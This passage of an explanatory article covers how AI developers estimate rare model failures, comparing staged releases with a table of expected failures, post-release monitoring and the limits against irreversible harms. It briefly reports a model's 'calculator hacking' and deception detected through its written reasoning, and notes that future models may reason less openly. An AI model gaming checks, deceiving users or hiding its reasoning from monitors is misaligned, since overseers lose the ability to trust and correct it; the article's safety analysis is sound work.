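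This would improve on fitting a line through ten points, because the researchers would have a reason beyond the data to trust their estimate. But nobody can yet do it for a large model. In their experiments with tiny models, Wu and Hilton got better results from importance sampling, and the center's later progress has been on mathematical problems and very small networks.

### Releasing a model in stages

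Companies can also release a new model to a few people first and watch for failures. Suppose a company sends 0.1% of its 1.2 billion weekly conversations to the new model in the first week, 1% in the second, 10% in the third and all of them in the fourth. The table shows how many failures to expect each week.

| Week | Conversations | Failures if the rate is 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
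|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 12 million | 12 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 120 million | 120 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 120 | 1.2 |

If the model fails once in a million conversations, the company would probably notice by the end of the second week, after about 13 failures. Without the staged release, about 1,200 failures would occur in the first week. Real use also includes new kinds of conversation that are missing from old records.

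The first users have to resemble the later ones, though. A company that starts with trusted customers learns little about what attackers can do, just as a drug trial that excludes frail patients reveals little about the drug's risks to them.

The company also has to keep measuring after full release. OpenAI learned how badly it had underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by running the same checks on real conversations after release. Williams and colleagues also found that a problem's rate often varied more over the weeks of one release than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Monitoring can catch only what the checker recognizes. OpenAI detects some kinds of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but future models may reason less openly, which could make such deception harder to detect.

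Monitoring can sometimes give a warning before anything goes wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that companies track the highest elicitation probability among the prompts people actually send. If it rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the company could restrict the model before the first harmful answer. This would work only for failures whose probability rises gradually.

Staged release is much less effective against a harm that nobody can undo. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon once in a billion conversations, there is an 88% chance that this won't happen in the first three weeks. The company would then release the model to everyone, and it would give such help about once a week. If the model gives such help during the first three weeks, the company can withdraw it within minutes but can't take back the instructions. If the company has published the weights,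 it can't withdraw the model either, because other people will have copies.

The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. For a 95% chance of no cases in a year of full use, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 trillion. The first three weeks would provide only 133 million conversations.
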